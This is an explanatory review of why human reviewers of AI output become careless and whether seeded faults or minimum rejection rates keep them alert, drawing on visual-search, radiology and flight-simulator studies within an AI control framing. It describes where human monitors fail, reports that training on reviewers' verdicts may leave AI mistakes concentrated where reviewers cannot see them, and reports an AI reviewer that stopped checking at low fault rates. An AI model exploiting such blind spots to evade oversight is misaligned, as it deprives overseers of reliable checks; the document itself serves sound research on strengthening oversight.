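# What makes human reviewers of AI output careless, and how many rejections keep them careful

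## What is being asked, and the terms needed

In human review of AI output, a person looks at what an AI system has produced and approves or rejects it before anyone relies on it. The output may be a mark on an exam, a shortlist of job applicants, a change to a program's code or a reading of a medical scan. The practice is common. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026), a study of how errors enter long-running AI work, cites a survey by Pan and colleagues in which 74% of 86 deployed systems, across 26 domains, relied mainly on human evaluation. Human review is also becoming a legal duty, as Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires people to oversee high-risk systems.

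When the AI system is good, almost all the outputs a reviewer sees have nothing wrong with them. A reviewer may correctly approve hundreds in a row, then approve a faulty one that looks like the others. The reviewer may not notice the lapse. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), a study of 36 people doing programming tasks with an AI agent, participants were often highly confident while missing the agent's silent defects.

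The first question is which conditions make people check AI output less carefully. The second is whether reviewers have to reject some minimum share of outputs to stay careful, and if so, what share. A manager who knew that share could keep the rejection rate at or above it, but nobody seems to have established it yet.

*Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025) describes an example of this work. In its workshops, experts in computer science and psychology received two exercises with 41 student answers each, which OpenAI's o4-mini model had already marked. They had 20 minutes in total to find out whether the marks were right, or a little under 15 seconds per answer. Many set out to check every answer and found this ineffective and frustrating.

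### Where the problem comes from

In AI safety, the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body, has stated the problem most clearly. It runs the Alignment Project, which *The Alignment Project by UK AISI* describes as a global fund of over £15 million for research on AI control and alignment. Alignment researchers try to build AI systems that do not attempt harm. Control researchers assume that a system may attempt it anyway, and look for ways to stop it.

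A control scheme usually starts with automated filters that screen what the AI does. UK AISI's *Cognitive Science*, the part of the project's research agenda that deals with human supervisors, predicts that a person will eventually have to confirm any costly action that a filter triggers. By default, this auditor may face "a stream of data which is nearly all fine", and UK AISI notes that it is difficult to sustain attention when looking for rare failures. These failures are serious, such as an attempt to poison training data, and the auditor may not know the code under review. UK AISI asks researchers to measure the biases that such a lopsided stream causes and to find ways to reduce them. It does not propose a minimum share of rejections, which is a possible remedy that would still have to be shown to work.

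The request has had some response. UK AISI received more than 800 applications in the first funding round and chose 60 projects, some of them in cognitive science. Separately, *AI alignment is a human problem*, by Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues, lists "limited attention and throughput" as one of five bottlenecks in human supervision of AI.

The underlying difficulty is much older than AI agents. In *Challenges of Human Oversight*, Langer, Dachselt and colleagues report on a 2025 seminar where one working group discussed issues such as attention, workload and automation bias, and described them all as "old human factors wine in a new bottle". (Human factors is the study of how people work with machines.) Much of the best evidence therefore comes from people who never reviewed an AI's output: baggage screeners, readers of mammograms, and volunteers watching an automated system in a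 flight simulator. Their results were measured, but applying them to someone approving an AI's code requires an inference, which is stronger in some cases than in others.

### The terms, on a stream of 1,000 outputs

Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, judge human oversight by whether it makes harm from the AI system less likely and less severe. The EU's data protection supervisor, EDPS (2025), likewise wants oversight to have a tangible, positive effect on outcomes. By that standard, a reviewer who has made many decisions may still be doing no good, depending on which outputs they reject.

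Suppose a reviewer works through 1,000 outputs, 20 of them faulty. The reviewer rejects 12 of the faulty ones and mistakenly rejects 10 sound ones.

| | Rejected | Accepted | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faulty outputs | 12 | 8 | 20 |
| Sound outputs | 10 | 970 | 980 |
| All outputs | 22 | 978 | 1,000 |

The *fault rate* is the share of outputs that contain a fault, here 20 in 1,000, or 2%. Researchers who study visual search call it target prevalence. The *rejection rate* is the share of outputs that the reviewer rejects, rightly or wrongly. Here it is 22 in 1,000, or 2.2%. The *catch rate* is the share of faulty outputs that the reviewer rejects, here 12 out of 20, or 60%. Psychologists call it the hit rate, and doctors call it sensitivity. The *false rejection rate*, or false alarm rate, is the share of sound outputs that the reviewer rejects, here 10 out of 980, or about 1%.

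In this example, eight faulty outputs got through even though the rejection rate almost matches the fault rate, so we can't infer the catch rate from the rejection rate.

People use the term *true negative rate* in two senses. In statistics it is the share of sound items that the reviewer correctly accepts ("negative" means that there is nothing to find). In the table that is 970 out of 980, about 99%. People who worry about reviewers' attention also use the term loosely for the share of the stream that is sound, which is 980 out of 1,000, or 98%. The statistical rate depends on the reviewer's decisions and would rise to 100% if the reviewer approved everything, whereas those decisions have no effect on the share of the stream that is sound. An instruction to "keep the true negative rate below 95%" could thus mean giving the reviewer more faulty items or rejecting more sound ones. From here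 on, "fault rate" means the share of the stream that is faulty, and "true negative rate" has only its statistical sense.

All of this assumes that somebody knows which 20 outputs are faulty, but people often disagree about what counts as a fault, and then nobody can calculate a catch rate. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025) discusses a hiring system that invites three of ten women and four of ten men to interview. The women's selection rate is 75% of the men's, which counts as evidence of unfairness under the standard in the example, but the person overseeing the system may have to judge whether the output really is unfair.

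### What a minimum share of rejections could mean

Rules of thumb about rejection rates already circulate among practitioners. tianpan.co's *Approval fatigue* (2026) lists a rejection rate of about zero among the signs that a human check is hollow. The AI Boardroom Brief's *Human in the loop* suggests that a company whose reviewers disagree with the AI less than 5% of the time should ask why it is paying for them. Neither offers evidence for its rule, and the second rule is wrong as a general test. If 2% of the AI's outputs are faulty, a reviewer who caught every fault and made no mistakes would disagree with the AI 2% of the time, which is below the 5% threshold.

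The same arithmetic limits what a required minimum rejection rate could achieve. If an employer demanded that this flawless reviewer reject 5% of the 1,000 outputs, the reviewer would have to reject 30 sound ones. The employer could instead add *seeded faults* (also called probes or catch trials), which are outputs already known to be faulty and put into the queue on purpose. Adding 30 of them gives 50 faulty outputs among 1,030. The *experienced fault rate*, which is the share of all outputs the reviewer sees that are faulty, whether real or seeded, is then just under 5%, although the AI's own fault rate is still 2%. So the sensible version of the second question is how high the experienced fault rate must be to keep a reviewer careful.

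*Counting the Bandages* (2026) tested an AI model, Claude Sonnet 5.5, as the reviewer of drafts that another AI had written from companies' financial statements. In 96% of its reviews, the model looked up either none or all nine of the items it could check. It switched from checking nothing to checking everything at a fault rate somewhere between 2% and 5%. The paper states that this result is not direct evidence about people. The switch also came near the fault rate at which checking broke even under the costs stated in the model's instructions, so different costs would presumably have moved it. If human reviewers weigh costs in a similar way, how many rejections it takes to keep them careful may differ from job to job.

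### Seeing a fault and being willing to reject

A reviewer can arrive at a catch rate of 60% in more than one way. Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study decisions made on uncertain evidence, treats two things separately, and Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, apply it to people looking for inaccurate or unfair AI outputs. *Discriminability*, written d', is how well the reviewer can tell faulty outputs from sound ones. The *criterion* is how much evidence of a fault the reviewer requires before rejecting. (The usual names in this literature are sensitivity and response bias. "Sensitivity" is an unlucky choice, since in medicine it means the catch rate.)

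Suppose the reviewer in the table reads no more closely than before but starts to reject outputs on slighter suspicion. On the theory's standard assumptions, if wrong rejections rise from 10 to 49, caught faults would rise from 12 to about 16. A reviewer who instead began to read each output more closely might also catch 16 faults, but still reject only 10 sound outputs. So if catches and false rejections both rise in an experiment with seeded faults, the seeding may have changed only the reviewer's willingness to reject.

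Discriminability may also be low to begin with. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026), which is about AI agents doing safety research, argues that optimisation pressure will concentrate the agents' remaining mistakes among those that human reviewers are least likely to catch. If developers train a system on reviewers' verdicts, the mistakes that reviewers notice tend to disappear and the others stay. The paper argues for this effect but does not measure it. If the argument holds, no number of rejections will help a reviewer who looks at a mistake and cannot recognise it.

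### Complacency, automation bias and vigilance decrement

*Reviewer complacency* means checking less carefully than the risk of faults warrants, because the reviewer does not expect faults. A reviewer who only glances at outputs is saving effort sensibly, and so is not complacent, if the outputs are almost never wrong and do little harm when they are.

Reviewers can become complacent without any weakness of character, because checking takes effort and, when faults are rare, nearly always turns up nothing. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) cites an analysis by Bastani and Cachon in which the pay needed to keep supervisors vigilant rises as the AI becomes more accurate. Wharton's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder* concludes that a firm might rationally prefer a less reliable AI system because it keeps the people around it engaged.

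Two other conditions produce the same missed faults and are easy to confuse with complacency. *Automation bias* is following a machine's advice instead of checking the available evidence. *Vigilance decrement* is the fall in detection as a monitoring task goes on. Suppose three teachers all approve the same wrong mark from an AI. The first was complacent and never opened the model solution, because the previous 69 marks had been fine. The second showed automation bias, because she had the solution open and found the student's answer puzzling but deferred to the AI's mark. The third showed vigilance decrement, because he expected errors and meant to judge independently but read past the mistake after two hours of reviewing.

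The remedies differ accordingly. The tired teacher needs rest, and *Human in the loop needs attention in the loop* recommends breaks, short blocks of review, and not leaving the largest or riskiest changes to the end of the day. For automation bias, it makes more sense to have reviewers form their own view before they see the AI's output. Complacent reviewers expect nothing to be wrong, so the remedy has to change that expectation. Rest will do little to change it, but seeded faults are one way to try. There is little reason to think seeded faults would also help someone too tired to read.

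In practice the conditions overlap, and a single missed fault is rarely enough to tell which of them caused it. Sterz, Baum and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, note that automation bias is a particular problem where systems are highly reliable, and that measures to counter it, such as training overseers or showing them the system's confidence, have had inconsistent effects.

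### The four factors

Four factors come up again and again as possible causes of careless review.

- **A low fault rate** teaches the reviewer that looking hard seldom pays, and people who search for rare targets miss a larger share of them (the low-prevalence effect).
- **Time pressure** cuts short the look that each output gets, so that the reviewer decides before reaching the fault or leans on the AI's verdict to save time.
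- **Repetition** wears attention down, and *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes how repeated approval requests can go on eroding scrutiny until approval is a reflex.
- **Trust** makes the AI's say-so count as evidence: in an experiment with more than 1,300 teachers, Monash Business School's *AI blind spot* reports, participants were less likely to correct an unfairly harsh grade if they believed that an AI had given it.

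In a real workplace these factors tend to occur together. A good AI system makes few mistakes, which earns it trust, and it produces work faster than anyone can read it, which makes reviewing repetitive and hurried. American Banker's *Another potential AI problem* quotes a hypothetical case in which an AI agent prepares loan documents in three minutes and a person takes 11 hours to verify them. A bank would probably want to shorten the verification. If its reviewers then began to miss errors, nobody could tell from the outcome alone which factor was responsible. That takes an experiment that changes one factor and holds the others constant. Psychologists have run many such experiments on the fault rate.

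## Searching bags for rare targets: the effect of the fault rate

Most of this research goes back to an experiment in *Rare targets are often missed in visual search* (Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner, 2005). Twelve volunteers looked through computer images that resembled X-rays of luggage. Each image showed 3 to 18 semi-transparent objects overlapping on a noisy background, and the volunteer pressed a key to say whether any of them was a tool. The researchers varied how often a tool appeared. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half the images contained one, 16% when 10% did, and 30% when 1% did.

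The catch rate fell from 93% to 70% as the fault rate fell from 50% to 1%. The kind of target stayed the same, so its rarity must have changed how people searched. The figure for 1% is based on fairly few tools, because each volunteer saw only about 20 in 2,000 images at that level. But other experiments have found effects as large or larger. In 2007, Wolfe's group had volunteers search X-ray images of bags for guns and knives, and they missed 46% of the weapons at the low fault rate.

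### Professionals, and much rarer targets

Volunteers have little training and little at stake, so Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, tested radiologists. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* (Wolfe, 2016) describes the experiment. Radiologists read 100 sets of mammograms in the laboratory, half of them with cancer. The researchers also added the same 100 cases to a hospital's normal workload over many months, so that cancer stayed about as rare as usual. (Screening in North America finds three or four cancers per 1,000 women.) In the normal workload, the radiologists missed about 30% of the cancers, more than double their miss rate in the laboratory, and raised somewhat fewer false alarms.

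Wolfe suggests that rarity may account for perhaps half of the cancers that screening misses. That claim is probably too strong, because the laboratory and the clinic differed in more than the fault rate. In the laboratory, the radiologists knew they were being tested and had no other patients to get through that day. An earlier laboratory study of radiologists, by Gur and colleagues in 2003, found that prevalence had no significant effect on accuracy. Still, Wolfe reports the same pattern in newly trained airport screeners and in specialists who read cervical cancer tests, so training does not seem to prevent it.

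Few experiments test target rates far below 1%, because a volunteer would have to search thousands of images to see a handful of targets. Mitroff and Biggs (2014), in *The ultra-rare-item effect*, got round this by using data from millions of searches in a baggage-screening game. Players searched for 78 illegal items, 30 of which each appeared less than 0.15% of the time. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*, players spotted those 30 items 27% of the time, compared with 92% for items that appeared more than 1% of the time.

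These percentages are the frequencies of single items, though, so a player who almost never met one of them could still find plenty of others. We therefore can't tell from the game how people behave when only 0.15% of a whole stream is faulty. It does suggest that someone who regularly finds common kinds of fault can still miss a rare kind, perhaps partly because they have hardly ever seen one. If this carries over to AI output, finding many wrong dates may not make a reviewer any better at spotting a poisoned data file.

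### Why people miss rare targets

People stop searching sooner when they expect to find nothing. Wolfe and Van Wert (2010), in *Varying target prevalence reveals two dissociable decision criteria in visual search*, call the stopping point the quitting threshold. As they made targets rarer, people took less time to answer that there was no target. Eye-tracking results fit this account. *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats* describes studies in which searchers looked at fewer objects per image as prevalence fell, and *Eye movement feedback fails to improve visual search performance* attributes many of the misses to people answering "no" before they had inspected the target. A reviewer of AI-written code might similarly read the first screen of a change and approve the rest unread.

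People also adopt a stricter criterion, so they no longer answer "yes" to an object that looks vaguely like a gun. Wolfe and Van Wert found that the criterion moved with prevalence while discriminability (d') stayed the same. When they put a target in 98% of the images, false alarms went up, but people did not answer "yes" any faster. If the low-prevalence effect came simply from rushing whichever answer is common, those answers should have sped up too.

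The remaining proposal is that people miss rare targets because they look first at things that resemble what they expect to find. Hout, Walenchok and colleagues (2015), in *Failures of perception in the low-prevalence effect*, had people look for two kinds of target at once, one common and one rare, with some target present half the time overall. Attention went more readily to the common kind. In another version, the experimenters showed the objects one at a time, so nobody could stop early or choose where to look, and people still missed more of the rare kind. Weaker guidance of attention can't explain that result, so rarity seems to affect recognition as well.

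In *Rare Targets Are Rarely Missed in Correctable Search*, Fleck and Mitroff (2007) raised the more mundane possibility that people had often seen the tool, but had pressed "no" so many times in a row that they pressed it again before they could stop themselves. Fleck and Mitroff gave 20 people a similar tool search and let half of them press an extra key to reverse their previous answer.

| Fault rate | Misses without the correction key | Misses with it |
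|---|---|---|
| 50% | 10% | 4% |
| 10% | 19% | 10% |
| 2% | 31% | 10% |

With the key, the effect of prevalence was no longer statistically significant, and about 94% of the corrections fixed a miss. People without the key slowed down just after missing a rare tool, even though nobody had told them about the mistake, which suggests they sometimes noticed it.

An undo button would be an easy fix if this result were general, but Peltier and Becker (2017), in *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*, cite two later studies that did not replicate it. Kunar, Rich and Wolfe (2010), in *Spatial and temporal separation fails to counteract the effects of low prevalence*, describe correction as reducing the effect without removing it. The original groups had only ten people each. Fleck and Mitroff doubted that habit explains misses in radiology, where a reader typically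 spends 30 to 90 seconds on a scan. Habit is a more likely cause of misses when someone approves an AI agent's requests every few seconds.

Rarity also affects some people much more than others. Peltier and Becker gave 141 students a search in which 10% of displays contained a target. Students who took longer to answer "no" were much more accurate (a correlation of 0.79). Peltier and Becker cite an earlier study of 40 people by Schwark and colleagues, in which three people caught none of the rare targets and eight caught all of them. If reviewers of AI output differ as widely, a fault rate that keeps one reviewer careful could be far too low for another.

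### How strict a reviewer ought to be

When almost no outputs are faulty, reviewers may be right to require stronger evidence before rejecting one, because a slightly suspicious output is most likely sound. Signal detection theory gives an exact rule for how suspicious an output has to look before a reviewer should reject it.

Suppose that every output gives the reviewer some evidence. The *likelihood ratio* is how many times more often evidence like that comes from a faulty output than from a sound one. If p is the fault rate, the odds that this output is faulty are

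likelihood ratio × p / (1 − p).

Accepting a faulty output has a cost, and so does rejecting a sound one, while correct decisions cost nothing. Rejecting is then the cheaper choice whenever the odds of a fault, multiplied by the cost of a miss, exceed the cost of a false rejection. Rearranged, the rule is to reject when

likelihood ratio > (1 − p) / p × (cost of a false rejection / cost of a miss).

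With equal costs, the required ratio is 1 at a fault rate of 50%, 9 at 10% and 99 at 1%.

To get catch rates from this, the theory assumes that the strength of the evidence follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, centred on zero for sound outputs and on d' for faulty ones. The reviewer should then reject anything above d'/2 + ln(required ratio)/d'. A d' of 2 describes a reviewer who can tell the two apart fairly well. At a fault rate of 1%, that reviewer's cut-off is 1 + 4.6/2, or 3.3. The average faulty output scores only 2, so the reviewer rejects just the most blatant tenth of the faulty outputs.

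| Fault rate | Cost of a miss | Required ratio | Catch rate | False rejection rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | Same as a false rejection | 1 | 84% | 16% |
| 10% | Same as a false rejection | 9 | 46% | 1.8% |
| 1% | Same as a false rejection | 99 | 10% | 0.05% |
| 1% | 99 times a false rejection | 1 | 84% | 16% |

Among 1,000 outputs with 10 faulty ones, this reviewer misses about nine of the faults and hardly ever rejects a sound output. A reviewer who kept the criterion that was right when half the outputs were faulty would miss only one or two, but would also reject about 157 sound outputs. If a miss and a false rejection are equally bad, the reviewer who misses nine is doing the job properly and is not complacent.

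In the last row of the table, a miss is 99 times as bad as a false rejection. This exactly offsets the rarity of faults, so the best catch rate returns to 84%. The reviewer should reject about 165 of the 1,000 outputs, although only about eight of those will be faulty. If the two mistakes were equally bad, the same reviewer should reject only one or two of the same outputs. At a fault rate of 1%, the right rejection rate can therefore be anything from about 0.15% to about 17%, or beyond, depending on how bad each mistake is. This is a good reason to doubt that a single minimum rejection rate could suit every job.

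### Whether people follow the rule

Fleck and Mitroff's averages allow a rough check of the rule against real searchers. For the group without the correction key, the misses and false alarms imply a d' of about 3.7 at all three fault rates, so discriminability did not change. These people required a likelihood ratio of about 9 to report a tool when half the images had one, 40 when 10% did and 170 when 2% did. A rule that treats misses and false alarms as equally bad gives 1, 9 and 49. People were therefore stricter than the rule at every fault rate, but the ratio they required rose only about 20-fold as tools became rarer, compared with 49-fold under the rule. These figures are rough because the whole group made only about 17 false alarms. A habit of pressing "no" would also lower both hits and false alarms, so it would look the same as a stricter criterion.

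This strictness is hard to defend because the experimenters had tried to make misses seem serious. They asked people to treat the task like airport security, told them it was imperative not to miss a tool, and warned them against slipping into automatic "no" answers. People still missed 31% of the tools at the lowest fault rate.

Money may work better than instructions. Koch and Perona (2009), in *Homo economicus in visual search*, varied both how often targets appeared and what people gained or lost by detecting or missing them. Detection still fell as targets became rarer, but people's choices maximized their expected reward once the researchers accounted for people not valuing rewards in proportion to their size. This supports the rule, provided its costs are measured as the reviewer feels them.

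Hadjipanayi, Ludwig and Kent (2023), in *Graded prioritisation of targets in search*, found that people detected rare targets more quickly and accurately when rewards were unequal than when they were equal. But when reward and prevalence conflicted, prevalence had the stronger effect. People therefore respond to incentives in the direction that the rule requires, but probably not by enough to restore the full 84%.

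In ordinary work the incentives may well be even weaker. A developer whose sound code is rejected complains the same day, whereas the damage from a missed fault may appear months later and affect someone else. Radiologists know that missing a cancer is far worse than calling back a healthy patient, yet the ones Evans and colleagues tested missed about 30% of the cancers in their normal workload.

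Peltier and Becker report that only one of the seven remedies Wolfe's group tried in 2007 increased detection. That remedy, bursts of frequent targets with feedback, also increased false alarms.

### When rare faults make people reject more

Rarer targets can also have the opposite effect, making people less strict about what counts as one. In 2018 Levari and colleagues showed people coloured dots, one at a time, on a range from purple to blue, and asked whether each was blue. Over the session they gradually cut the share of dots from the blue half of the range from 50% to 6%. People began to call dots blue that they had earlier called purple. The researchers called this *prevalence-induced concept change*, and it also occurred when the share of blue dots dropped suddenly.

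They found the same thing with threatening faces and with proposals for scientific studies. In the proposals experiment, people acted as ethics reviewers, and when unethical proposals became rare, they judged more of the ambiguous ones to be unethical. Reading proposals and deciding which to reject is more like reviewing AI output than looking for a hammer is.

Such a reviewer could look diligent. Suppose that an AI system improves, so that in every 1,000 outputs 10 are faulty instead of 50, and that its reviewer starts to reject 40 borderline but acceptable ones. If the reviewer catches every fault before and after, the rejection rate stays at 5%. A manager who watched only the rejection rate would not notice that four out of five rejections were now mistakes.

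Lyu, Levari and colleagues (2021), in *Feedback moderates the effect of prevalence on perceptual decisions*, tested whether feedback explains why rarity makes people stricter about what belongs to a category in some experiments and more lenient in others. Levari's dot experiment had given no feedback. In the new study, 60 people recruited online did the dot task twice, once being told after every answer whether it was right and once without feedback. Half the dots were blue in the first 200 trials, but only 10% were in the next 400, and participants weren't told about the change. Once blue dots were rare, people became less likely to call a given dot blue if they had feedback, as in the bag searches, and more likely to if they didn't. Their ability to tell blue dots from the others hardly changed in either case. A second experiment, in which 48 people judged whether shapes were rounded or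 bumpy, gave similar results.

Lyu and colleagues explain this by what people know about their own answers. Without feedback, a person notices only that they keep answering "no", may suspect that they have become too strict, and compensates by saying "yes" to doubtful cases. With feedback, the person also learns which answers were wrong. When there are few targets to miss, most of the mistakes are false alarms, so the person says "yes" less often. The order of the rounds also mattered in the experiment with shapes. People who had the feedback round first stayed strict in the round without it, and the widening did not appear.

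In the dot and shape tasks, people judged a single item. *The low-prevalence effect vs. prevalence induced concept change* (Cox, 2026), a conference poster, reports something similar for search. People looked for a letter T among Ls, with a T present in either 80% or 20% of the displays. The 106 people who got feedback missed more Ts when Ts were rare. The 98 who got no feedback showed no reliable change in misses but raised more false alarms.

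### What the combined experiments show

Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, pooled 62 comparisons from 29 publications on visual search. Each compared a low prevalence, between 1% and 30%, with one near 50%. People's criterion for saying "yes" was stricter at low prevalence by 1.80 standard deviations (Hedges' g, 95% confidence interval 1.46 to 2.14), which is very large by the standards of psychology. Discriminability differed by only 0.13, with an interval that includes zero (−0.11 to 0.37). So rarity mainly changes how willing people are to say "yes", and a higher fault rate may simply make reviewers reject more outputs, sound and faulty alike.

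Experiments that gave feedback after every answer had a criterion shift about 0.97 larger than experiments without feedback. The interval is wide (0.08 to 1.86), so the size of the difference is uncertain even if the direction is right. Feedback at the end of a block of trials made no detectable difference, but all the evidence on that came from one publication.

Caruso and colleagues also found that the shift in criterion grew roughly linearly, by about 0.05 for each additional percentage point between the two prevalence levels. They saw no sign of a fault rate below which people suddenly became careless, unlike the abrupt switch in the AI reviewer of *Counting the Bandages*. But most of the low-prevalence conditions fell between 2% and 5%, with few below 1% or above 10%, so the analysis could easily have missed a sudden change outside that range.

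The true effect may be smaller than 1.80. Smaller studies tended to report larger shifts, which can happen when journals publish mainly striking results. Caruso and colleagues think differences between the experiments are the more likely cause. They also had to leave out more than half of the roughly 140 eligible comparisons for lack of data.

Reviewers of AI output rarely learn right away whether an approval was correct. Caruso and colleagues warn that experiments with constant feedback may exaggerate the low-prevalence effect for workplaces where feedback is rarely immediate. They describe two recent studies, one on spotting road hazards and one on identifying cancerous blood cells, in which withholding feedback made the stricter criterion disappear.

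Yet Fleck and Mitroff gave no feedback, and people without the correction key still missed tools three times as often at 2% as at 50%, probably because they read on the screen before every set of 200 images whether tools would be common or rare. Feedback seems to matter because it teaches people how rare targets are, and they can learn that in other ways. A reviewer who has read that an AI system is right 99% of the time already knows that faults are rare before opening the first output.

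## Monitoring automation in a flight simulator: the effect of reliability

In the bag searches, people had to inspect every image themselves. People who supervise automation have a further reason not to look, because software is already monitoring for problems. *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993) measured how much they miss. Across two experiments, 40 people flew a simple flight simulator on a computer while software looked after the engine gauges and sometimes failed. *Adaptive Automation and Human Performance* (Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues, 1992) had already described the main experiment, which had 24 participants.

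### Constant and changing reliability

Each participant did three jobs at once. They used a joystick to keep a drifting target in the centre of a window, and they switched pumps on and off to keep two fuel tanks at the right level. They also had to back up the software that monitored four temperature and pressure gauges. Sixteen times in every ten minutes, a malfunction moved one gauge's pointer away from the middle. The software usually detected this, lit a red warning light and corrected the gauge in four seconds. When the software failed, a green "OK" light stayed on, and the participant had ten seconds to spot the pointer and press a key. The gauge then reset itself, so a participant who missed a malfunction might never know.

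The researchers told participants to focus on the steering and the fuel, but warned them that the software was not completely reliable and they had to catch whatever it missed. For some participants the software always caught 14 of the 16 malfunctions (87.5%), and for others it always caught 9 (56.25%). For the rest it switched between those two levels every ten minutes. After 100 minutes the researchers turned the software off, and everyone had to find the malfunctions themselves for the last 20 minutes.

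| Software's reliability | Malfunctions left to the participant in 10 minutes | Total over 100 minutes | Share that participants caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant, 87.5% | 2 | 20 | About 32% (both constant levels together) |
| Constant, 56.25% | 7 | 70 | About 32% (both constant levels together) |
| Alternating | 2 or 7 | 45 | Over 80% after the first 40 minutes |

The 32% comes from *The Adaptive Function Allocation for Intelligent Cockpits (AFAIC) program* (Morrison, 1993), a collection of US Navy research that includes later papers by the same group. This figure must be for the people whose software had constant reliability, since the others caught more than 80%. When people watched the gauges without the software's help, they caught over 75%.

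The constant and alternating groups did not differ significantly in the first ten minutes, but they did in every ten-minute block after that. Once the software was off, the constant group improved but still did worse than the alternating group. Experienced pilots also did worse with automation, though by a smaller margin. In a comparison included by Morrison, eight pilots caught about 70% of malfunctions by hand and about 55% when backing up the software.

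Parasuraman and colleagues had predicted the difference using psychologist Ellen Langer's idea of *premature cognitive commitment*, which holds that people commit to a view of a device when they first encounter it and hold that view more firmly each time the device behaves the same way. People should therefore settle on an opinion of software early if it fails at a steady rate, but not if the rate keeps changing. The results fit this explanation, but the experiment measured only the failures people caught, not what they thought of the software.

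These results don't fit well with the idea that a minimum share of rejections keeps reviewers careful. If each malfunction the software missed counts as a faulty output, the fault rate among malfunctions was 12.5% at the higher level of reliability and about 44% at the lower one. Yet detection did not differ significantly between the groups with constant high and constant low reliability. The alternating group also had fewer failures to find than the constant low group (45 against 70) and caught a much larger share of them. Changes in the fault rate seem to have kept people alert, while a high but steady rate did not.

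The fault rate may still matter. If the researchers split their 24 participants evenly, each constant level had only six people, so the experiment could easily have missed a real difference. In another experiment from 1993, May and colleagues found that people detected more failures when the automation was less reliable, although they still did worse than people working by hand. Singh, Tiwari and Singh tested 120 people without pilot training at three levels of reliability and found that constantly high reliability made people more complacent.

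People and software together let fewer malfunctions through in the alternating condition, even though the alternating software missed more on its own. With constant reliability of 87.5%, the software missed two malfunctions in every ten minutes, and a person who caught 32% of them would let about 1.4 through. The alternating software missed an average of 4.5, and a person who caught 80% of those would let 0.9 through. This is a rough calculation, but Parasuraman and colleagues also found that people and software together did better in the alternating condition. An employer could get some of the same variation without making the AI system worse by adding seeded faults in bursts instead of at a steady rate, though this experiment can't show whether that would work.

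### When monitoring was the only job

In the other 1993 experiment, participants didn't have to steer or manage fuel. Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh found that these participants detected the software's failures very efficiently, whether its reliability was constant or changing. So the people who missed two thirds of the failures could presumably see them well enough but were busy with other tasks.

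A separate experiment in the 1992 report is consistent with this. People who monitored the gauges by hand responded faster when software took over the steering or the fuel, although the benefit wore off with practice. Parasuraman and Manzey's (2010) research review, *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, likewise ties complacency to situations in which manual and automated work compete for attention.

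If this carries over to AI output, a developer who approves an agent's requests while writing other code is at more risk of carelessness than someone whose whole job is to review. But having only one job doesn't guarantee careful review. The participants who only watched gauges had four pointers to track, and a failure occurred every few minutes. Radiologists have no second task while reading mammograms, and they still miss many cancers. Reviewing a long change to a program also involves competing tasks, such as reading the code, running the tests and remembering what the change was meant to do.

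### Rarer failures and more trust

Software that misses one malfunction in eight would be far too unreliable for a real cockpit. But testing people with much better software is slow, as it is with very rare targets in a bag search, because there are so few failures to notice. At the simulator's pace of 16 malfunctions in ten minutes, software with 99% reliability would miss about one an hour, so showing each participant 20 failures would take about 21 hours. Researchers usually get around this by giving each person a single failure and counting how many people notice it.

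In 1996, Molloy and Parasuraman tested whether people would notice a single automation failure during a 30-minute session. Some people flew the whole simulator, some only monitored the gauges, and some did a much simpler visual monitoring task. Those who flew the whole simulator were worse at noticing the automation failure than at noticing malfunctions under manual control. They were also more likely to notice the failure in the first ten minutes than in the last ten. The same decline appeared in the simple task, so part of it was probably ordinary vigilance decrement, which has little to do with trust in the software. People who only monitored the gauges did equally well early and late.

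Bailey and Scerbo (2007), in *Automation-induced complacency for monitoring highly reliable systems*, tested levels of reliability that they considered realistic. Participants flew by hand while monitoring several simulated aircraft displays, and part of the research tested whether they would detect a single failure over three sessions. Bailey and Scerbo concluded that realistic reliability severely impaired monitoring, and that monitoring got worse as people gained experience with the system. Bailey (2004), in *The Effects of Operator Trust, Complacency Potential, and Task Complexity*, a dissertation that appears to describe the same two studies, specifies that this decline occurred with highly reliable systems.

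Detection therefore seems to get worse as failures become very rare, as it does in visual search. We can't determine from these experiments how steep the decline is or where it starts. They used different displays and tasks, so the 32% from 1993 and the results of the single-failure studies shouldn't be plotted on one curve. The lack of a difference between 56% and 87.5% reliability is also weak evidence about the range in which good AI systems operate.

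An obvious explanation is that reliability makes people trust the system, and trust makes them stop checking. In both of Bailey and Scerbo's studies, people trusted the system more and monitored it less well when it was more reliable. Bailey also found that people who reported more trust, more confidence and more frequent use of automation were worse at monitoring overall.

The same figures could have other explanations. People may check a reliable system less because checking rarely finds a problem, and come to trust it for the same reason, without the trust itself affecting how much they check. Poor monitoring may also have kept trust high. In the 1992 experiment, a malfunction that nobody caught went away after ten seconds, so a person who missed most of the failures had little reason to lose faith in the software.

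Trust can't easily explain everything in these studies either. Bailey found that the complexity of the monitoring task was among the most important influences on performance, and a display that takes more thought to read is harder to monitor whether or not people trust the system. To isolate the effect of trust, researchers have to change it while keeping the system the same, for instance by telling people different things about who or what made a judgement. Experiments with recruiters and teachers have done this.

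### Does a missed failure prove complacency?

Moray and Inagaki argued in 2000 that researchers were too quick to call people complacent. A person with several tasks can't watch the gauges all the time, and shouldn't. Even someone who divides their attention as well as possible will sometimes be looking at the fuel when a gauge goes wrong. By their definition, people are complacent only if they check less often than they should, so researchers must first work out how often people should check.

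Malfunctions in the simulator lasted ten seconds, so a person who glanced at the gauges every 30 seconds and recognised every malfunction they saw would catch a third of them, close to the 32% caught in the constant condition. A person who glanced every 12 seconds would catch 83%, about as many as people caught in the alternating condition. Both are fully alert whenever they look, and we can't tell from the catch rate alone whether looking every 30 seconds is too seldom.

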